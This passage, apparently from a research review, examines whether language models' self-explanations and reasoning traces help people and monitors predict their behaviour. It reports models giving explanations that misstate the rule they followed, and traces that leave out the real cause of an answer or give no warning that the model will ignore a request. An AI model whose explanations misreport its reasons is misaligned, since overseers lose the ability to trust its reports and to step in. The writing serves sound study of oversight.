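One of those dilemmas shows how an explanation can mislead. A car can go straight on and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men, although its explanation implied that it would go straight on again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

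Both of GPT-5.2's choices fit the rule "spare the women", which its explanation didn't mention. Two cases can't prove that the model followed this rule, but they rule out the one it gave. However, Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models generally conceal social bias. In the income questions, misleading explanations became more common when a person's education or occupation was changed, but not when their race, sex or age was.

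The last column of the table counts only cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues describe these explanations as highly misleading, but some of the predictors may have been wrong before they read them. A predictor with an honest explanation can also be wrong because the model answers partly at random, though this accounts for only a minority of the errors. The researchers sampled two models repeatedly and estimated that someone who always knew each model's most likely answer would achieve gains of 78% and 91%, compared with actual gains of about 35%.

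The researchers tested whether explanations help because they reveal something about the model or because any sensible explanation would help. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the top three models in each family, the gains were 30% to 36% with a model's own explanations and 28% to 33% with the substitutes. A model's own explanations helped more in all five families, but the substitutes provided roughly nine tenths of the gain.

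Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining tenth as evidence that models have privileged access to how they make decisions. A simpler interpretation is possible, because a model's explanation can match its answer without the model examining its own workings. If a model associates short employment with people leaving their jobs, that association will shape both its answer and anything it writes on the subject.

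### Finding behaviour nobody expected

Tables of patients and employees have a limited number of features, and an explanation can mention most of them. The cause of a strange reply in an ordinary conversation could be almost anything in the text. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find such replies and test what causes them:

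1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from the public WildChat collection, up to 30 times each.
2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour.
3. The second model suggests causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the first model answers again, and a third model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
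4. A judge model checks whether the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so a max of 10 and a min of 2 give results from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers.

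When the investigating model renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 answers. Showing Gemma only the function made no real difference, which ruled out the surrounding code as the cause. With a comment explaining what the parameters did, the error rate was still 73%. Gemma apparently treated "max" as the upper limit because of its name.

An investigation costs about $1 to $2. If an operator can rerun the model safely, an experiment like this is better evidence than any explanation from the model. Such experiments are harder when an agent's actions have real consequences, and there can be a very large number of edits worth trying.

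Karvonen and colleagues used the results to make a prediction test. Each item pairs a transcript with an edit, and the task is to predict whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. The edits that had little effect are still plausible guesses about what affects the behaviour, because the investigator had thought them worth testing.

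### Tools that read activations

A model's activations are the numbers it calculates as it processes each piece of text. They contain information that doesn't appear in the transcript, so they might reveal why the model behaved as it did. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools for reading them.

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The predictor chooses part of the transcript and asks, for example, what the model was representing there.
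- A natural-language autoencoder is trained to write a description of an activation in ordinary words. The predictor chooses up to 32 word-pieces at a time and gets a description for each.
- A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into a small number of active features from a large collection. For each word-piece, the predictor sees the 15 most active features, each with a short label such as a topic.

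The main predictor was Claude Opus 4.8, which could use a tool up to five times per question. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for 1,294 questions about Gemma 3 27B.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
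| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The researchers also tried more tool calls, different instructions and a second model under study, but found no improvement.

The most likely reason is that the tools show which concepts are present but not which ones affect the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link in only three of the 479 cases where an edit changed the behaviour. They contained weaker clues in 47% of those cases, but also in 30% of the cases where the edit had no effect. Most of these clues repeated what a careful reader could already see in the transcript.

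An accurate description can still mislead a predictor, as happened in an earlier run. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a famous streamer's channel. The name was the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt, and changing that setting ended the behaviour. The predictor noticed the default and answered correctly when it didn't have the autoencoder's descriptions. When it did, their mentions of famous streamers led it to conclude that Gemma had picked a celebrity.

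The same kinds of tool did help in earlier tests, in which researchers had trained a model to have a secret, such as a hidden word. The secret may show up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, which makes it easy to spot. When behaviour occurs naturally, its cause is usually a phrase in the prompt, which would be expected among the active concepts anyway.

The tools may still be useful despite these results. The researchers didn't let predictors change a model's activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Developers also use such tools on questions that nobody can settle by editing a prompt, such as whether a model suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Nobody knows how well the tools work on those questions, but their failure on questions with known answers is a reason to trust them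 less.

### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues then used the experiments as training data. They showed a model its own transcript, asked whether a certain edit would have changed its behaviour, and rewarded it when its yes-or-no answer matched the measured result. They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B this way, using roughly 40,000 examples for each.

Both models improved substantially on unseen cases, including conversations from a different source. They ended up predicting about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the same transcripts. That is impressive for the smaller model, but an operator could get similar forecasts by using Opus 4.8.

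The training also carried over to cases where a user's hint might have swayed the model. In one version, the user described a quarrel and added an opinion about who was to blame. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted in practically every case that removing the opinion would change its answer. Afterwards it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the answer did change and 9% of those where it didn't. Before training, the larger model identified none of the cases in which the opinion had mattered, and afterwards it identified only 11%.

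To test for privileged access, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same records of Qwen's behaviour, then repeated the test with records of Llama's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Mayne and colleagues' finding that models explain themselves best seems to conflict with this result, but the outsiders in their study had less information. They saw none of the other model's answers and explained their own matching answers instead, while Karvonen's outsiders trained on about 24,000 examples of the other model's behaviour. A model's advantage in explaining itself may disappear once an outsider has a long enough record of its behaviour.

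Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. Before this training, their explanations didn't help predictors. Afterwards, they helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations were specific and confident but often wrong.

### People become more confident than accurate

Almost all the predictors so far have been language models, which are cheaper and faster to test than people. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both people and language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They made follow-up questions in seven ways, for instance by replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

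Explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 30 percentage points for the weaker of two model judges and about 15 for the stronger. The judges could decline to predict, so some of the improvement may have come from more guesses rather than better ones.

Twenty-eight volunteers did the same task with GPT-4's answers and explanations. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

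The volunteers' notes suggest that explanations helped when they included a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. After reading in one explanation that US school programmes provide lunches to eligible students, a volunteer correctly inferred how GPT-4 would answer a question about whether lunch was guaranteed. Other explanations included convincing details that were irrelevant to the next answer. One volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

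The model judges agreed with the volunteers' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. An explanation that helps a language model make predictions may therefore do little for a human operator. The human results come from only 28 volunteers, so they are too imprecise to rule out a somewhat larger benefit, or none.

### Highlighted evidence and written reasons

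An explanation of a model's answer can be the model's own written reasons, or it can come from methods related to LIME and SHAP, which change parts of a text to find out which parts affect the answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared the two kinds. Three small models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

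| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Reasons written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Influential text, rewritten fluently by another model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
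| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Single words did not help, presumably because they lacked context. Rewriting the evidence in fluent prose removed most of its value, so explanations that read better can be less informative.

The step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of the information in it was about the passage. When the judge used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models, the gain was still 18 points on average, compared with 24 for Llama itself. About three quarters of the gain therefore depended little on which model had written the reasoning.

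One of the paper's examples raises another doubt. The follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning should be about a different question, but it states that the passage doesn't mention that office. Questions about the same passage can overlap, but if the reasoning often answered the follow-up question, the judge was sometimes reading the answer instead of predicting it.

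As a further check, Hong and Roth trained small models to imitate the models under study, with and without those models' explanations. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently helped. The benefit of highlighted sentences did not reliably carry over to the small models.

### Why the results differ

Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations improved prediction, while Karvonen and colleagues found that they didn't, at least without special training. One difference is how the researchers chose their cases. Mayne and colleagues used ordinary decisions, which a model might well explain with the ordinary reason. CHIVE selects behaviour that a capable reader finds surprising, so the ordinary reason is more likely to be wrong. For example, Gemma's explanation would presumably not mention that the name "max" had led it to misread a function.

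The predictors also started with different amounts of information. Without explanations, Mayne's predictors saw only which of two answers the model had chosen. Karvonen's predictors saw the whole reply, which may already have contained the model's working, so adding an explanation gave them less new information.

How much explanations help also depends on the strength of the predictor. In Mayne's study, they raised the accuracy of the weakest predictor from 65.0% to 76.9% and that of the strongest from 79.4% to 84.2%. Part of the improvement came from reducing one kind of error. When the model's answer had stayed the same, predictors without explanations wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, and explanations lowered this to between 12% and 20%. The strongest predictors made this error less often even without explanations, so there was less to correct.

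Some simple arithmetic shows how the same explanation can help one predictor and harm another. Suppose it corrects 40% of the predictions that would have been wrong and spoils 5% of those that would have been right. If *a* is the accuracy without it, then

*change in accuracy = 0.40 × (1 − a) − 0.05 × a*

| Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 75.8% | +10.8 points |
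| 80% | 84.0% | +4.0 points |
| 90% | 89.5% | −0.5 points |

The 40% and 5% are invented, but they nearly reproduce Mayne's results for the weakest and strongest predictors. A predictor with 90% accuracy makes few mistakes that an explanation could correct and many correct predictions that it could spoil. A similar effect could be why the explanations that Karvonen's models learned to write helped weak predictors and hurt strong ones.

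An operator who already has good forecasts from a system's record should test whether explanations improve on those forecasts. It is much easier to show that explanations help someone who knows nothing else about the system.

### Reasoning traces

A model writes its reasoning trace before it answers, so the trace can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the trace may leave out something that affected the answer, or include reasoning that didn't.

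Reasoning traces can still help with prediction. When Karvonen and colleagues ran CHIVE on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on, predictors that saw only the transcript reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 in the tests without reasoning. The visible reasoning is a plausible cause, but the behaviours also differed between the tests.

How much a trace helps seems to depend on the task. Traces were far better than later explanations on Hong and Roth's passages, slightly worse on their general-knowledge questions, and consistently worse for the Qwen models in Mayne's study. A trace about a passage tends to repeat facts useful for the next question. For a decision about a patient, the predictor mainly needs to know which features mattered. Mayne's traces averaged more than five times the length of the explanations, which may have made that information harder to find.

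Researchers usually test whether traces are faithful by planting a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer B. If the model's answer changes when they remove the hint, a faithful trace should have mentioned it. This test is becoming less informative because such hints seldom change newer models' answers. According to Mayne and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no workable test specifically for faithful reasoning. Good results with hints may not carry over to ordinary questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points with hints but only 2 on general benchmark questions.

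CHIVE can find unfaithful traces without planting anything. A user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. Qwen chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first programme on the list, in all 30 answers, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the programme's popularity. When the investigating model moved the programme to the end of the list, Qwen chose it in only four of 30 answers, so its position had mattered far more than its popularity.

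In another case, a user wanted an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, but Qwen wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 answers. In 27 of the 30 traces, it planned the story without considering how to portray him, so someone reading those traces would have had no warning that it was about to ignore the request. When the investigator replaced Wilson's name with an invented one, the peace-seeking version appeared in only three answers.

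These two selected examples from a small model show that a trace can look sensible while omitting the main cause of what the model does next, but they can't show how common this is.

A trace doesn't have to explain a model's behaviour completely to be useful for monitoring, as long as it usually shows when the model is about to misbehave. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's traces are less likely to show this than GPT-5.6 Sol's. That makes Astra's traces less useful for monitoring, even if everything in them is true.

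Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs involve serious misbehaviour and the traces reveal 80% of those 20. Four bad runs then remain among the 984 that look clean, or about 0.4%. If the traces reveal only 40%, 12 remain among 992, or about 1.2%. A run that looks clean is then three times as likely to be bad, but the operator could not see this from the traces of those runs. Operators therefore need to remeasure how much traces reveal each time they change the model.

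### Do operators predict better, or only trust more?

Operators often have no time to ask for an explanation before deciding whether to step in. Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Explanation to Avert Surprise*, propose that autonomous agents offer short explanations when they are about to do something their human teammates won't expect. In the MD-88 climb, for example, a message that the aircraft would no longer stop at 5,000 feet might have prevented the surprise.

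Gervasio and colleagues want these explanations to stop people from losing trust in a system because its behaviour looks faulty. That is sensible when the system is working properly, but if the system is making a mistake, a reassuring explanation could persuade the operator not to intervene. A rise in trust therefore isn't evidence that an explanation has worked.

The available experiments with people give some reason for concern. Hong and Roth's volunteers gained much more confidence than accuracy. In Schuff and colleagues' study, heat maps made people feel better able to predict a program's behaviour but did not improve their predictions.

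Neither experiment put people in charge of a running system. Operators may learn which explanations to ignore after seeing many outcomes, but the volunteers had little chance to learn this. Operators may also be busier and read less carefully. The results are a reason for caution about relying on operators' opinions of an explanation, but they can't show how trained operators would perform.

Showing operators a plan may work better than showing them reasons, because they can see what the system intends to do next without having to infer it. The curved line on a Boeing 757's map similarly shows where the aircraft is heading. But the aircraft's computer calculates that line from physics, whereas an agent's plan is more text from the model, and the agent may do something else. Operators can use old transcripts to count how often the agent carried out the step it had announced, particularly before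 irreversible actions such as deleting files.

A proper experiment would pause recorded runs just before an important action and ask operators how likely the agent is to take it. Some operators would see only the actions so far, some would also see the agent's plan, and others would also see its reasons. The researchers could grade the forecasts with the Brier score and ask about trust separately. Some runs would need to show the agent departing from its plan or giving a false reason, because in those cases an operator who trusts the explanation would fail to step in.
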